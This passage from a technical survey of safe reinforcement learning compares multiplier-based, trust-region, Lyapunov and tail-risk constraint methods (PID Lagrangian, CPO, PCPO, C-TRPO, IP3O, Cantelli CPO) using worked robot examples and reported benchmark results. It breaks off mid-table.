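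Dividing the whole objective by 1 + λ keeps a large multiplier from producing huge policy updates that can wreck the network. At λ = 4, the reward has a weight of 0.2 and the cost a weight of 0.8, and at λ = 99 the weights are 0.01 and 0.99.

In experiments with Doggo, a simulated four-legged robot with 12 joints, integral control alone produced long, high waves of cost when K_I was small. A larger K_I made the waves shorter and smaller until they disappeared, but returns also fell because the multiplier jumped between extremes and left the agent little time to learn the task. Adding a proportional term, with K_P at 0.25 or 1, removed most of the oscillation for any K_I above 0.0001, and returns stayed fairly high until K_I reached about 0.1. A designer can therefore choose K_I from a roughly thousandfold range. The slowest multipliers oscillated most, which fits badly with the classical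 advice to change the multiplier slowly.

The right λ also depends on the scale of the rewards. If a designer multiplies all rewards by 10, the best λ is 10 times larger, and every controller setting has to change too. Stooke and colleagues correct for this by scaling the cost gradient to the same length as the reward gradient. With this correction, learning in a simple navigation task was nearly the same for reward scales from 0.1 to 10.

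Later comparisons are less favourable. *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between a PID multiplier and an ordinary one, even after considerable tuning. In a task with a simulated car, the PID version had a lower average cost, 13.7 against 16.7, but its worst 1% of episodes had costs of at least 83, against 64 for the ordinary one. In *CSPO*'s experiments, PID control did much better than PPO-Lagrangian on a running half-cheetah but much worse on a task in which a simple robot drives to a series of goals, where it earned a reward of 6.4 against 21.8. PID control also requires tuning three gains instead of one step size, and gains that suit one robot may be wrong for another. There is still a good case for some proportional control because its mechanism is clear, but the original results probably overstate what a designer will get from default settings.

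Zhang and colleagues take this approach further. Their controller, mentioned earlier for its large cut in violations, estimates the combined effect of everything it doesn't model, such as the agent suddenly learning to run, and compensates for it. The integral and PID updates are special cases of its formula. They have tested it only in simulation.

### Many constraints at once

Each added constraint needs its own multiplier, and a single constraint that is hard to satisfy can ruin training for all the others. Roy and colleagues showed this by giving their game character an impossible requirement, never to touch the ground, for 7.5 million steps, then replacing it with a feasible one for the last 2.5 million. The multiplier grew throughout the first phase. The critic's error diverged, performance collapsed, and the character didn't recover after the requirement became feasible.

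Their remedy is to make the weights add up to 1:

λ_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(a₀) + exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

Training adjusts the parameters z₁ to z_K. The main task, represented by a₀, gets whatever weight is left. If there are five constraints and all six parameters are equal, each gets a weight of about 0.17. Raising one z by 3 increases that constraint's weight to 0.80 and leaves 0.04 for the task. A violated constraint can still dominate, but the size of the updates stays bounded. With this change, the character's training stayed stable through the impossible phase.

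A standard multiplier drops to 0 when its limit is easy to meet. An exponential never does, so a drawback of normalisation is that constraints the agent already satisfies keep some weight. The task also gets very little weight while the agent is looking for a feasible policy. This is why the agent with five constraints, described earlier, met all of them and ignored its goal. It had found a trivial way to behave that broke no rules, and it could only reach the goal by passing through policies that broke some.

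The added constraint on reaching the goal fixed this by giving the goal its own success multiplier, which grows for as long as the agent fails. But the agent rarely reaches the goal early on, so this constraint gives it little to learn from. Roy and colleagues therefore also apply the success multiplier to the main reward, which includes small rewards for getting closer. The main reward's weight is the larger of the leftover weight and the success multiplier. They call this a bootstrap constraint. With it, the agent learned the task much faster and still ended up within all five limits on lava, speed, energy, jumping and looking at the marker.

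The same method worked on a large outdoor map with buildings, mountains and jump-pads, with four constraints, although training took up to 50 million steps instead of 10 million. The success requirement for that map was lowered from 99% to 80%. The requirement in a bootstrap constraint has to be achievable, because otherwise the success multiplier behaves like that of any other impossible constraint and competes with the safety limits.

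Their training schedule also shows a trade-off that affects every multiplier. A small batch gives a noisy estimate of J_C, while a large one takes time to collect or contains data from old policies. When they updated the multipliers often on large batches of mostly old data, they got a lot of overshoot, because the updates to λ were based on behaviour the agent had already abandoned. They settled on updating the policy every 200 steps and the multipliers every 2,000, using only the latest 2,000 steps.

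### A penalty that reacts during the policy update

Even a PID controller changes λ only between policy updates. The augmented Lagrangian method instead puts the reaction into the policy's own objective, by adding a penalty that grows with the square of the violation. The method dates from 1969. Lu and colleagues use it to get a guarantee for the final policy. In terms of costs, their agent maximises the reward

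r − c · max(0, λ + β(J_C − d))

where β sets the strength of the extra penalty, and J_C is the cost return of the policy that the agent is currently improving. The weight on the cost therefore changes as the policy changes.

This is enough to fix the delivery robot. With β = 20 and λ = 0, the weight is 20(p − 0.3) when p is above 0.3. At p = 0.5 the weight is 4, and the two routes tie. If the robot crosses more often than that, the weight exceeds 4 and the long route is better. If it crosses less often, the short route is better. The best policy is therefore a mixture of the two routes, which no fixed weight could single out. After each round, λ rises by β/2 times the violation.

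| Round | λ | Best share of short routes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 0.325 |

The distance to the limit halves in every round. The policy approaches the optimal mixture, so there is no need to store old policies. λ approaches 4 without going past it.

However, each round's problem is harder, because the reward now depends on the policy's own cost return and the usual equations for a fixed reward don't apply directly. Lu and colleagues prove that a suitable form of gradient ascent still finds the best policy when there is a separate parameter for each state and action. Their method needs on the order of 1/ε² rounds and 1/ε⁶ gradient evaluations in total to get within ε of both the best feasible return and the limits. Halving ε therefore takes about four times as many rounds and 64 times as many evaluations.

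Some earlier last-iterate methods are faster on small problems, with rates of 1/ε² or even log(1/ε), but the new method extends to policies built from a fixed set of features, with any number of constraints and without unusual changes to the algorithm. Its main assumption is that every state has some chance of being the starting state. For the delivery robot, some episodes would have to begin on the forbidden floor. The bound gets worse as the smallest starting probability shrinks. For policies built from features, the bound also requires that the features can represent the necessary policies almost perfectly.

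None of this covers neural networks, for which Lu and colleagues report results comparable to those of PPO-Lagrangian and CPO on Safety-Gymnasium tasks. In a small grid world, their method converged smoothly while a standard primal-dual method kept oscillating, but a feature-based version of PPO-Lagrangian did about as well. So far, the evidence supports using the method for steadier training and a better-founded final policy, but not for higher scores.

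*How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) reports the same steadying effect in policies that build an action by gradually removing noise. With the augmented Lagrangian, oscillations were smaller and the return to the safety threshold was much faster. The extra term takes almost no computation. In the paper's timings, an ordinary agent took 10.1 seconds with the augmented Lagrangian and 10.5 with the standard one.

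*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the idea to constraints that must hold separately in each state, which requires a second neural network to output a multiplier for every state. The paper shows that training this network by ordinary gradient ascent makes oscillation worse, because updating one state's multiplier also distorts the others. The augmented term compensates because it takes effect before the network has adjusted its multipliers.

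### Adjusting the correction to the slope of the cost

*CSPO* starts from a different weakness of multiplier methods. These methods respond in the same way to violations of the same size, even though a small change to the network's parameters can change the cost return a lot for some policies and hardly at all for others. If the violation is g and the gradient of the cost return has length G, the shortest step back to the limit has length g/G, to a first approximation. For a cost return of 35 and a limit of 25, the violation is 10, so the step has length 5 if G = 2 and 0.5 if G = 20.

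The method builds this into the weight on the cost by dividing the violation by G². The multiplier methods in this section then differ mainly in what they add to λ:

| Method | Weight on the cost |
|---|---|
| Standard | λ |
| Proportional and integral control | max(0, λ + K_P(J_C − d)) |
| Augmented Lagrangian | max(0, λ + β(J_C − d)) |
| *CSPO* | λ + κ · max(0, J_C − d) / G² |

Here κ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly the agent should return to the limit. The addition in *CSPO* is zero for every feasible policy, so the new problem and the original one have the same candidate solutions (points that satisfy the standard first-order conditions for a constrained optimum). *CSPO*'s convergence result is broader than that of Lu and colleagues because it covers any smooth policy network with bounded gradients, but weaker because it guarantees only a point where small changes no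 longer help, which may be far from the best policy. The number of steps again grows as 1/ε⁶.

*CSPO* ended below the limit of 25 in all nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks tested, with five random seeds per task. In the four navigation tasks, it had the highest return of the methods that met the limit. In a button-pressing task, for example, its return was 10.2, compared with 9.1 for PPO-Lagrangian. The results for running robots are more mixed. On the half-cheetah, its return was 2,008, while a PID multiplier reached 2,798 and also met the limit.

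The recovery times support the explanation behind the method. After exceeding the cost limit, a simulated humanoid took an average of 2.3 training epochs to get back under it where the cost's slope was shallow and 6.2 where it was steep. It kept about 99% of its reward even in the steep regions, as expected if the method takes more careful steps there.

The experiments used a different κ for each type of task, 0.85 for running and 0.3 for navigation, although the paper also proposes a formula that sets κ from the size of the violation. The method also needs a good estimate of the cost's gradient, and the paper warns that this estimate can be noisy when costs are sparse or change abruptly, which is true of many indicator costs.

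### Keeping the multiplier out of what the agent learns

A different approach accepts that λ will move and tries to make the movement harmless. Girstl and colleagues train a successor representation M(s, a, s′), which is the expected discounted number of visits to state s′ after taking action a in state s. It is closely related to the occupancy measure, except that it starts from a particular state and action and doesn't add up to 1. Multiplying the visits by rewards or by costs gives both action values:

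Q_R(s, a) = Σ M(s, a, s′) · r(s′)

Q_C(s, a) = Σ M(s, a, s′) · c(s′)

The agent then picks the action with the highest Q_R − λ · Q_C. The multiplier affects only this choice, not the training targets, so the networks don't need retraining just because λ has changed. Separate critics have this advantage too, but each has to learn the environment's dynamics on its own. With a successor representation, changing the cost function also requires only new values of c. If the owner waxes a different part of the floor, the robot already has an estimate of how often each action leads there.

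In practice there are too many states to list, so a network turns each state and action into a short list of features, and simple weights on those features predict the reward and the cost. Girstl and colleagues compared this agent, SafeDSR, with a version that learns a single value for r − λc and with algorithms from OmniSafe. The agents had to cross one, two or three rooms containing areas that cost 1 per step, with a cost limit of 5 per episode.

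With one room, agents with PID multipliers did best. By the end of training, they reached the goal within the limit in over 80% of episodes, compared with about 70% for SafeDSR. With more rooms, only SafeDSR did so consistently, in over 60% of episodes with two rooms and over 30% with three. When the costly areas were then moved, updating only the cost and reward weights was enough to change the agent's route. The agent still found a feasible path when the permitted and costly areas changed places almost completely.

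These results are weaker evidence about successor representations than they seem. Girstl and colleagues tuned SafeDSR for the task but ran the OmniSafe algorithms with default settings. They also had SafeDSR take a random action a quarter of the time, and they suspect that poor exploration limited many of the other algorithms. The single-value version caught up considerably in the two-room task when it trained for longer.

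The method also has limits in principle. The visits in M are the old policy's, so if a new cost calls for very different behaviour, the agent has to retrain M. It also can't have good features for places that the old costs kept it away from, which is why it adapted better after pretraining on random observations from the whole map. The method handles only a small number of discrete actions, and earlier work found that features like these are hard to learn in complex environments. Finally, the agent always picks the action with the highest value, apart from random exploration, so on the two-route problem it would switch back and forth as in the trace, but without relearning its estimates each time.

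### Diagnosing a training run

A plot of the return, the cost return and λ over time is usually enough to tell these problems apart.

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| λ grows without end | No policy meets the limit, or the agent hasn't found one yet | Train on the cost alone to see how low it can go |
| The reward collapses while λ is large | The penalty dominates the updates, or the critic's error is diverging | Divide the objective by 1 + λ, or normalise the multipliers |
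| The cost spikes periodically and λ peaks after it | The multiplier reacts too late, or to data from old policies | Add proportional control or a quadratic penalty, and use fresh data |
| The agent meets every limit but ignores the task | The constraints leave the task too little weight | Add a bootstrap constraint |

A normalised multiplier can't exceed 1, so the first symptom of an impossible limit is instead a multiplier that stays close to 1 while its constraint remains violated.

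The robot with α = 0.1 shows that a flat line for λ is weaker evidence of success than it looks. Before deploying a policy, a designer should freeze it and measure its cost return over new episodes. When choosing among several saved policies, the one with the lowest cost in this test may just have been lucky, so it needs a second test on episodes not used to choose it.

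## Limiting violations at every policy update

A primal-dual method can let the agent break its limit for a long time before the multiplier grows large enough to deter it. In the earlier trace, the delivery robot crossed the forbidden floor in each of its first six rounds. These crossings hardly matter in a simulator, but if the robot learns in a real warehouse, each one damages the floor, and a good final policy doesn't undo the damage. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) calls the lack of any guarantee for the policies produced during training a major drawback of primal-dual methods.

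Several methods try to keep every intermediate policy within the limit or close to it. To do this, they have to predict a new policy's cost return from the old policy's data, before the agent has tried the new policy.

### Predicting the cost return of a new policy

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), the 2017 algorithm by Achiam and colleagues, starts from the identity that compares two policies through advantages:

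J_C(π′) − J_C(π) = E[A_C^π(s, a)] / (1 − γ)

This average is over the new policy's own states and actions, but CPO substitutes the states that the old policy visited.

The robot that crosses the forbidden floor only after two right turns in a row illustrates the effect of this substitution. Suppose it currently turns right with probability 0.5 at each junction, so its cost return is 0.25 without discounting.

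| New probability of turning right | True change in cost return | Predicted change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 0.7 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.56 | 0.40 |

The prediction is too low because it assumes the robot still makes the first right turn only half the time. The error grows with the square of the change in probability, so it is negligible for small updates and serious for large ones.

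Achiam and colleagues prove a limit on this error for any two policies:

J_C(π′) − J_C(π) ≤ predicted change + 2γεD / (1 − γ)²

Here D measures how much the action probabilities of the old and new policies differ. It is half the sum of the absolute differences in each state, averaged over the states that the old policy visits. The quantity ε is the largest absolute value, across all states, of the new policy's average cost advantage.

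An update that adds this whole error term to the predicted cost would keep every policy within the limit, as long as the first one is feasible. With a similar term for the reward, the return would never fall either. But at discount factors near 1 the error term is so large that the policy would hardly move. CPO therefore drops it from the constraint and restricts the policy to a trust region instead:

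maximise E[A_R^π(s, a)] over new policies π′, subject to

- J_C(π) + E[A_C^π(s, a)] / (1 − γ) ≤ d
- average KL divergence between π′ and π ≤ δ.

The KL divergence also measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. D can be at most √(δ/2), so the usual setting of δ = 0.01 lets the policy shift up to about 7% of its probability between actions in an average state.

### How much the guarantee allows

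Putting this value of D into the error term gives the worst case for a single CPO update:

J_C(π′) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γε / (1 − γ)²

The factor that multiplies ε depends heavily on the discount. The table uses δ = 0.01, and its last column shows the highest cost return any policy can have when the cost is an indicator.

| γ | Factor multiplying ε | Highest possible cost return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 12.7 | 10 |
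| 0.99 | 1,400 | 100 |
| 0.995 | 5,629 | 200 |

Achiam and colleagues used γ = 0.995 and a limit of 10 for their ant robot. With a plain indicator cost and ε = 0.1, the bound permits a cost return of about 573, almost three times the most any policy could incur. Reducing the permitted excess over the limit to 1 with the same ε would require a δ of about 3 × 10⁻⁸, about 300,000 times smaller than theirs.

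One factor of 1/(1 − γ) comes from summing errors over the whole horizon. The other covers the case where one changed action sends the agent into unfamiliar states for the rest of the episode, which most changes don't do. When the two-junction robot goes from 0.5 to 0.6, the error term at γ = 0.995 is about 8, although the actual error is 0.01 and no policy for this robot has a cost return above 1. The bound explains why small steps are safer, but it is too loose to certify a training run with ordinary settings.

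### Computing the step

Even the trust-region update is too hard to solve exactly for a neural network. CPO replaces the return and the cost return by straight-line approximations and the KL divergence by a quadratic one. Let θ be the network's parameters, g and b the gradients of the return and the cost return, and H the matrix of second derivatives of the KL divergence. The problem for a step x is then

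maximise gᵀx, subject to J_C(π) − d + bᵀx ≤ 0 and ½xᵀHx ≤ δ.

Geometrically, the trust region is an ellipsoid around the current policy, and the limit is a flat surface that may cut through it. If the whole ellipsoid lies on the feasible side, CPO takes the same step as an unconstrained trust-region method. If the surface cuts the ellipsoid, CPO takes the best step on the feasible side, which has the form

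x = η · H⁻¹(g − λb)

where η sets the length. CPO therefore has a multiplier too, but it calculates a new λ from scratch at every update instead of adjusting the last one. With a single constraint there is a formula for λ. The matrix H is too large to invert for a big network, so the algorithm approximates the products it needs by an iterative procedure, the conjugate gradient method.

Sometimes the policy is so far over the limit that no step in the trust region can bring it back. CPO then ignores the reward and takes the longest permitted step in the direction that lowers the cost:

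x = −√(2δ / (bᵀH⁻¹b)) · H⁻¹b

Any of these steps may still fail because of the approximations. A backtracking line search therefore tests the proposed policy against the original constraints and shortens the step until the policy passes, but the test uses estimates from the old policy's data, so it can't detect errors that come from visiting new states. The worst-case bound applies to an exact solution of the trust-region problem, even if the previous policy was infeasible, but not to the approximate step the program takes or to a recovery step.

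To leave some margin, Achiam and colleagues also constrained a larger cost than the one they cared about. They trained a small network to predict the probability of entering an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps (20 for the ant) and added this prediction to the cost. The agent then incurs cost before it reaches the unsafe region. In their experiments, this almost completely made up for CPO's approximation errors, although CPO came close to meeting the limit without it.

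### The 2017 comparison with primal-dual training

Achiam and colleagues trained three simulated robots: a point mass, a four-legged ant and a simple humanoid. The two tasks were Circle, which they also used in their fixed-penalty test, and Gather, in which the robot collects apples and should avoid bombs. They tested every combination except the humanoid in Gather, with five random seeds for the point mass and ten for the other robots.

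The primal-dual version had the same trust region and line search as CPO, so the two differed mainly in how they set the multiplier. CPO brought the cost almost directly to the limit in all five tasks. With the point mass, it followed the limit almost exactly. The primal-dual version usually ended within the limit but often overcorrected or undercorrected on the way. Its clearest failure was the cost spike described earlier, which happened when the robot in Ant-Circle learned to run.

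As a remedy, Achiam and colleagues tried starting the multiplier at a high value, 1,000, and letting it fall. With the point mass, this kept the agent within the limit but substantially reduced its return. They also argue that a high starting value wouldn't prevent a spike like the ant's, because the multiplier could fall to a low value before the robot discovers the new behaviour.

The comparison is good evidence that recalculating the multiplier helps when an agent's abilities change suddenly, but weaker evidence against primal-dual methods in general. The researchers tried only two step sizes for the multiplier, 0.001 and 0.01, and no one in this field used PID control until 2020. In four of the five tasks, the published cost curves also show the enlarged cost instead of the true one. Ray and colleagues later got much weaker results from CPO on Safety Gym.

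### Taking the reward step first and projecting back

*Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (Yang et al., 2020) splits each update into two steps. The algorithm, PCPO, first takes the best trust-region step for the reward, ignoring the cost. If the resulting policy exceeds the cost limit, PCPO replaces it with the nearest policy that meets the limit, measured by either the KL divergence or the Euclidean distance between parameters.

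PCPO needs no line search or separate recovery step. It applies the same two-part update to a policy that starts far over the limit, and the projection can move the policy further than the trust region would allow. This can speed up recovery, but the projection relies on a linear approximation of the cost, which gets less reliable as the step gets longer.

When an update starts from a feasible policy, PCPO with the KL projection has the same worst-case bound as CPO, so the bound is just as loose at γ = 0.995. Yang and colleagues also prove a bound for a policy that is already over the limit, in which δ grows with the square of the current violation. Both bounds apply to the exact projection, but in practice PCPO uses linear and quadratic approximations much like CPO's.

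Projecting afterwards can waste part of the step. Suppose a policy with two parameters is exactly at its cost limit, the reward rises equally with both parameters, and the cost rises only with the first. If H weights both parameters equally, CPO puts the whole step into the second parameter. PCPO moves diagonally and then undoes the change to the first parameter, so it makes about 71% of CPO's progress.

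Yang and colleagues tested PCPO on two robot tasks from the CPO paper and two traffic tasks with fairness constraints. On average, PCPO had less than a third of the constraint violations of earlier methods and about 15% more reward. It has not kept this reward advantage in later comparisons on running robots.

### A trust region that shrinks near the limit

CPO's cost constraint has no effect until a step would reach the limit, so the policy can approach at full speed and then overshoot because of a small error in the estimated cost. Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2024), in *Embedding Safety into RL*, changed the shape of the trust region to prevent this. Their method, C-TRPO, adds a second term to the KL divergence:

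distance = KL divergence + β · B

B depends on how much of the policy's remaining allowance, d − J_C, an update would use up. In the exact version, B grows to infinity as the new policy's remaining allowance approaches zero, so a trust region of any finite size contains only feasible policies.

With a logarithmic version of B, β = 1 and δ = 0.01, one update can use up at most about 13% of the remaining allowance. A policy that is 10 below its limit can raise its cost return by about 1.3, and one that is 1 below can raise it by about 0.13. Changes that earn more reward at no extra cost are as easy as before, so the policy tends to move alongside the limit instead of straight towards it. As β approaches zero, the method becomes CPO.

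The exact update never breaks the limit if the first policy is strictly feasible, but nobody can compute it because it requires the true cost return of a policy the agent hasn't tried. The practical version relies on the same kind of prediction as CPO and can cross the limit. When it does, it reduces only the cost until the cost return is down to 80% of the limit, then resumes improving the reward. Because of this recovery rule, it doesn't need a feasible start. Its only guarantee is a worst-case bound of CPO's type with a somewhat smaller error term.

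Milosevic and colleagues compared C-TRPO with nine other methods on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five seeds and 10 million steps per run. Their main safety measure was cost regret, the total amount by which the cost return exceeds the limit over all training updates. Updates below the limit count as zero, so they can't offset violations at other updates.

| Task | CPO | PCPO | C-TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
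| Ant, running | 1,324 | 251 | 244 |
| Half-cheetah, running | 1,142 | 81 | 105 |
| Hopper, running | 3,568 | 1,423 | 1,056 |
| Humanoid, running | 117 | 56 | 186 |
| Racecar, circle | 2,247 | 4,060 | 1,466 |
| Point robot, goal | 2,532 | 2,674 | 2,460 |
| Point robot, pushing | 2,701 | 1,825 | 2,626 |
| Car, buttons | 6,067 | 7,334 | 6,300 |

On three of the four running robots, C-TRPO's regret was 70% to 91% lower than CPO's, and its return was within 2% of CPO's on all four. PCPO was about as safe on these robots, but its returns were 17% to 57% lower than CPO's. In the last three tasks, C-TRPO's regret was almost the same as CPO's, probably because hazards in navigation tasks produce sparse, noisy costs. In a separate test on the ant, adding noise to C-TRPO's cost estimates increased its regret.

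C-TRPO's improvement doesn't come only from its recovery rule. When Milosevic and colleagues gave CPO the same rule, CPO still had more regret than C-TRPO without the rule.

*CSPO* includes an independent test of C-TRPO and CPO with a cost limit of 25. C-TRPO finished below the limit on all five running and swimming robots, including the hopper, where CPO finished at 28.1. C-TRPO finished over the limit in three of the four navigation tasks, with costs between 28.3 and 34.8, and CPO also exceeded it in three of the four. Neither method can therefore be relied on to keep a navigating robot within the limit, even at the end of training.

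### Giving each state its own budget

The methods so far check one number, the total expected cost. If the designer can turn the total into a condition on each state, the agent can check its choices one state at a time. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, do this with an idea from control theory. Engineers use Lyapunov functions, which behave like a store of energy that a system keeps losing, to prove that the system settles down. In a constrained problem, the function L(s) acts as a budget for all the cost from state s onwards. It has to meet two conditions:

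- The budget at the start is at most d.
- In every state, the expected cost of the current step plus the expected budget of the next state is at most L(s).

Any policy that meets the second condition everywhere has a cost return of at most d, because the cost incurred at each step plus the budget left for later steps never exceeds the budget available at that step. For a given L, the condition is linear in the action probabilities, so the agent can find the best permitted ones in each state by solving a small linear programme.

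The method builds L from a baseline policy that is already feasible. Suppose the baseline has a cost return of 0.1, the limit is 0.3 and a trip takes ten steps on average. Dividing the unused 0.2 by ten can give every step an extra allowance of 0.02. In each state, the new policy may choose actions whose expected cost is up to 0.02 higher than under the baseline. The improved policy then becomes the baseline for the next round. Chow and colleagues also consider putting all the extra allowance into the state that the baseline visits least often, which maximises the sum of the allowances over all states.

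With exact values for L and the transition probabilities, every policy during training is feasible. The permitted policies are certain to include the best feasible one only if the baseline is already close to it, which Chow and colleagues acknowledge is hard to check. In large problems a neural network has to estimate the values, so feasibility is no longer strictly guaranteed. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) describes two versions for continuous actions. One projects the policy's parameters onto the feasible set, much as PCPO does, and the other corrects each action before the robot carries it out.

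The need for a feasible baseline is a restriction, as *Lyapunov-based uncertainty-aware safe reinforcement learning* (2021) also points out. For the baseline, Chow and colleagues suggest a policy that minimises the cost and ignores the reward. Such a policy is easy to find for the delivery robot, which can always take the long route. A walking robot that incurs a cost whenever it falls would fall while learning one, so the designer would need a simulator or a hand-written controller.

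### Counting the cost already incurred

Satija, Amortila and Pineau (2020), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Backward Value Functions*, get a condition for each state without constructing a Lyapunov function. They add a critic that looks backwards and estimates how much cost the agent has typically incurred by the time it reaches a state. It learns from the same data as an ordinary cost critic, but its target is the current cost plus the estimate for the previous state. The condition in each state is then

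cost so far + expected future cost − current cost ≤ d

The current cost appears in both estimates, so the formula subtracts it once. If robots following the current policy have incurred an average cost of 0.2 when they reach a junction, and the limit is 0.3, the policy may incur an expected cost of at most 0.1 from there. Because the 0.2 is an average over episodes, a robot that has already incurred an unusually high cost gets the same allowance as one that has incurred none.

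Satija and colleagues prove that a feasible policy stays feasible as long as the action probabilities in every state change by no more than

(d − J_C) / (2 · c_max · T²)

where c_max is the largest cost of a step and T is the length of an episode. With an indicator cost, 500 steps, a limit of 10 and a current cost return of 5, the policy can shift 0.001% of its probability per update. The permitted change shrinks to zero as the policy approaches the limit. Practical training takes much larger steps, so this guarantee is as remote from real runs as CPO's.

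For robots with continuous actions, the method moves each proposed action by the smallest amount that satisfies the condition, using a linear approximation of the cost critic. The approximation gives a simple formula for each correction, but the proof doesn't cover it. The conditions on the states are also stricter than the original limit, so the final policy may earn less than the best feasible one. Satija and colleagues don't establish how much less.

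### Rewarding the agent for staying clear of the limit

Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, gave up on a guarantee for each update and tried to make violations less attractive in advance. Their method, IP3O, is a variant of PPO with a penalty that depends on x, the predicted cost return minus the limit. The penalty is η times

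- x, if x is zero or positive
- α · (exp(x/α) − 1), if x is negative.

Below the limit the penalty is negative, so the agent earns a bonus for keeping its cost further below the limit. The bonus levels off at ηα, which stops the agent from giving up the task to collect a larger bonus. The effective weight on the cost is η above the limit and decreases smoothly below it. With the paper's setting of η = 20 and α = 0.5, the weight is about 2.7 when the cost return is 1 below the limit. With α = 0.1, it is less than 0.001 at the same distance, so the agent gets almost no warning before it reaches the limit.

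Hazra and colleagues state a theorem that this penalty has the same solutions as the constrained problem if η is at least as large as the best multiplier. The delivery robot is a counterexample. Its best multiplier is 4, well below η = 20, but with α = 0.1 the penalised optimum takes the short route in 14% of deliveries instead of 30%. The optimum falls where the fading weight equals 4, which is always 1.6α below the limit. This gap matters much less with a limit of 25 than with one of 0.3. Their second theorem includes a loss of optimality from the bonus. Neither theorem bounds the violation in any single update, and the method doesn't need a feasible start.

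The IP3O experiments covered three sets of simulated tasks, all with a cost limit of 25. On running robots with α = 0.5, IP3O kept to the limit and earned more reward than most of the other methods that did. On tasks with balls and cars, using α = 1, it had the fewest violations but earned slightly less reward. In Safety-Gymnasium navigation, with α = 0.1, the agent earned much better rewards but frequently broke the limit. In a test on two running robots, lowering α to 0.1 also raised the reward and brought frequent violations, while raising it above 0.5 did little for safety.

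Hazra and colleagues chose α separately for each set of tasks, which makes their comparison with other methods less convincing. Their results for PCPO, one of the baselines, also differ from those of Milosevic and colleagues. In their runs, PCPO earned higher returns than IP3O on the ant and the half-cheetah but struggled to find a feasible policy. Milosevic and colleagues found that PCPO was one of the safest methods on the same two robots and had the lowest returns. Anyone choosing between these algorithms should therefore run them on their own task and record the policy's cost after every update, not just the last one.

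## Keeping the agent out of invalid states altogether

A limit of 1 on the expected cost per episode permits a policy that has a cost of 0 in 99 episodes and 100 in the hundredth. A delivery robot with this policy stays off the forbidden floor for 99 trips and then gets stuck there for 100 steps. If people work on that floor, the designer needs a stricter requirement.

### Four stricter requirements

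The table applies four such requirements to the robot that gets stuck, with a limit d = 1 and a tolerated share of episodes ε = 2%. Costs are undiscounted and never negative.

| Requirement | Definition | Does the robot meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on the probability of a costly episode | At most a share ε of episodes cost more than d | Yes, only 1% do |
| Limit on the average of the worst episodes | The worst share ε of episodes cost at most d on average | No, they average 50 |
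| Limit at every moment | The running total never exceeds d in any possible episode | No |
| Limit of zero | No possible episode has any cost | No |

The first is also called a chance constraint or a value-at-risk limit, and the second a conditional value-at-risk limit. A policy that meets any of the four also meets those above it. However, a policy can meet the first and still break the ordinary limit on the average, because the first would allow the robot's hundredth episode to cost 10,000.

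Requiring the total cost to stay within the limit at every moment, and not just at the end, matters only when a cost can be negative. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a car that refuels on the way, where refueling is the negative cost. The car's total consumption may be within the limit at the end of the trip even if it would have run out of fuel before refueling.

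### What an ordinary cost limit can already do

An ordinary constrained method can enforce the first requirement for invalid states if the limit is small enough. The probability of entering an invalid state at least once never exceeds the expected number of steps spent in such states, as Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) note in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. A limit of 0.02 on an undiscounted indicator cost therefore guarantees that at most 2% of episodes enter one. This limit can be far too strict. The robot that gets stuck enters an invalid state in only 1% of episodes, but its expected number of steps there is 1, fifty times the limit. Applying the cost only on the first entry avoids this problem, because the expected cost return is then exactly the probability of entering.

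A limit of zero is even simpler in theory, because if no cost is negative, an average cost of zero means every episode costs zero. For a small problem with a known model, solving the linear programme with d = 0 gives the best policy that never enters an invalid state.

Training with d = 0 is much harder. The violation J_C − d can't be negative when d is 0, so the multiplier can never decrease. The usual proof of a zero duality gap also fails to apply, because it requires a policy whose cost is strictly below the limit, and no such policy exists. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) observe in *Evaluating Model-Free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-Critical Tasks* that with a limit close to zero, the agent often either stops improving or ends up above the limit.

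Another approach limits the expected future cost in every state the agent visits, using a threshold of 0.1. With an indicator cost and γ = 0.99, a state from which a violation is certain in 100 steps has a future cost of about 0.37. This exceeds the threshold, so the agent has to avoid that state even though the violation is far off. But a 10% chance of a violation at the current step is still within the threshold.

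### Limiting the tail of the cost distribution

To limit the probability of a costly episode, a designer can give each episode a cost of 1 if its total exceeds d and 0 otherwise, then run an ordinary method with a limit of ε. But at ε = 2%, a batch of 100 episodes contains only about two costly ones, and the agent has to use those two to estimate both its violation rate and how to reduce it. Limiting the average cost of the worst 2% of episodes has the same problem, and the estimates get noisier as ε shrinks.

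*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, first posted in January 2026, uses all the episodes instead. It relies on Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

P(total cost ≥ μ + k) ≤ σ² / (σ² + k²)

Setting k = d − μ and requiring the right side to be at most ε gives

μ + σ · √(1/ε − 1) ≤ d

At ε = 2%, the square root is 7, so the average cost must be at least seven standard deviations below the limit. For a normal distribution, about two would be enough. The inequality requires a larger margin because it holds for every distribution with the same mean and standard deviation.

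The standard deviation depends on the square of an episode's total cost, which isn't a sum of per-step costs. The method turns it into one by replacing each step's cost c with c² + 2yc, where y is the total cost of the earlier steps. For an episode with costs of 1 and 2, the new costs are 1 and 4 + 4 = 8, which add up to 9, the square of 3. The agent's state must then include y. The rest of the algorithm is a trust-region update like CPO's, with one constraint on the mean and another from Cantelli's inequality.

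The experiments used a 2% threshold and 30 random seeds per task. In the table, "CPO" uses the indicator for costly episodes, and "worst-case CPO" limits the average cost of the worst episodes. All figures are averages over the second half of training.

| Task | Method | Episodes over the limit | Seeds within 2% | Reward |
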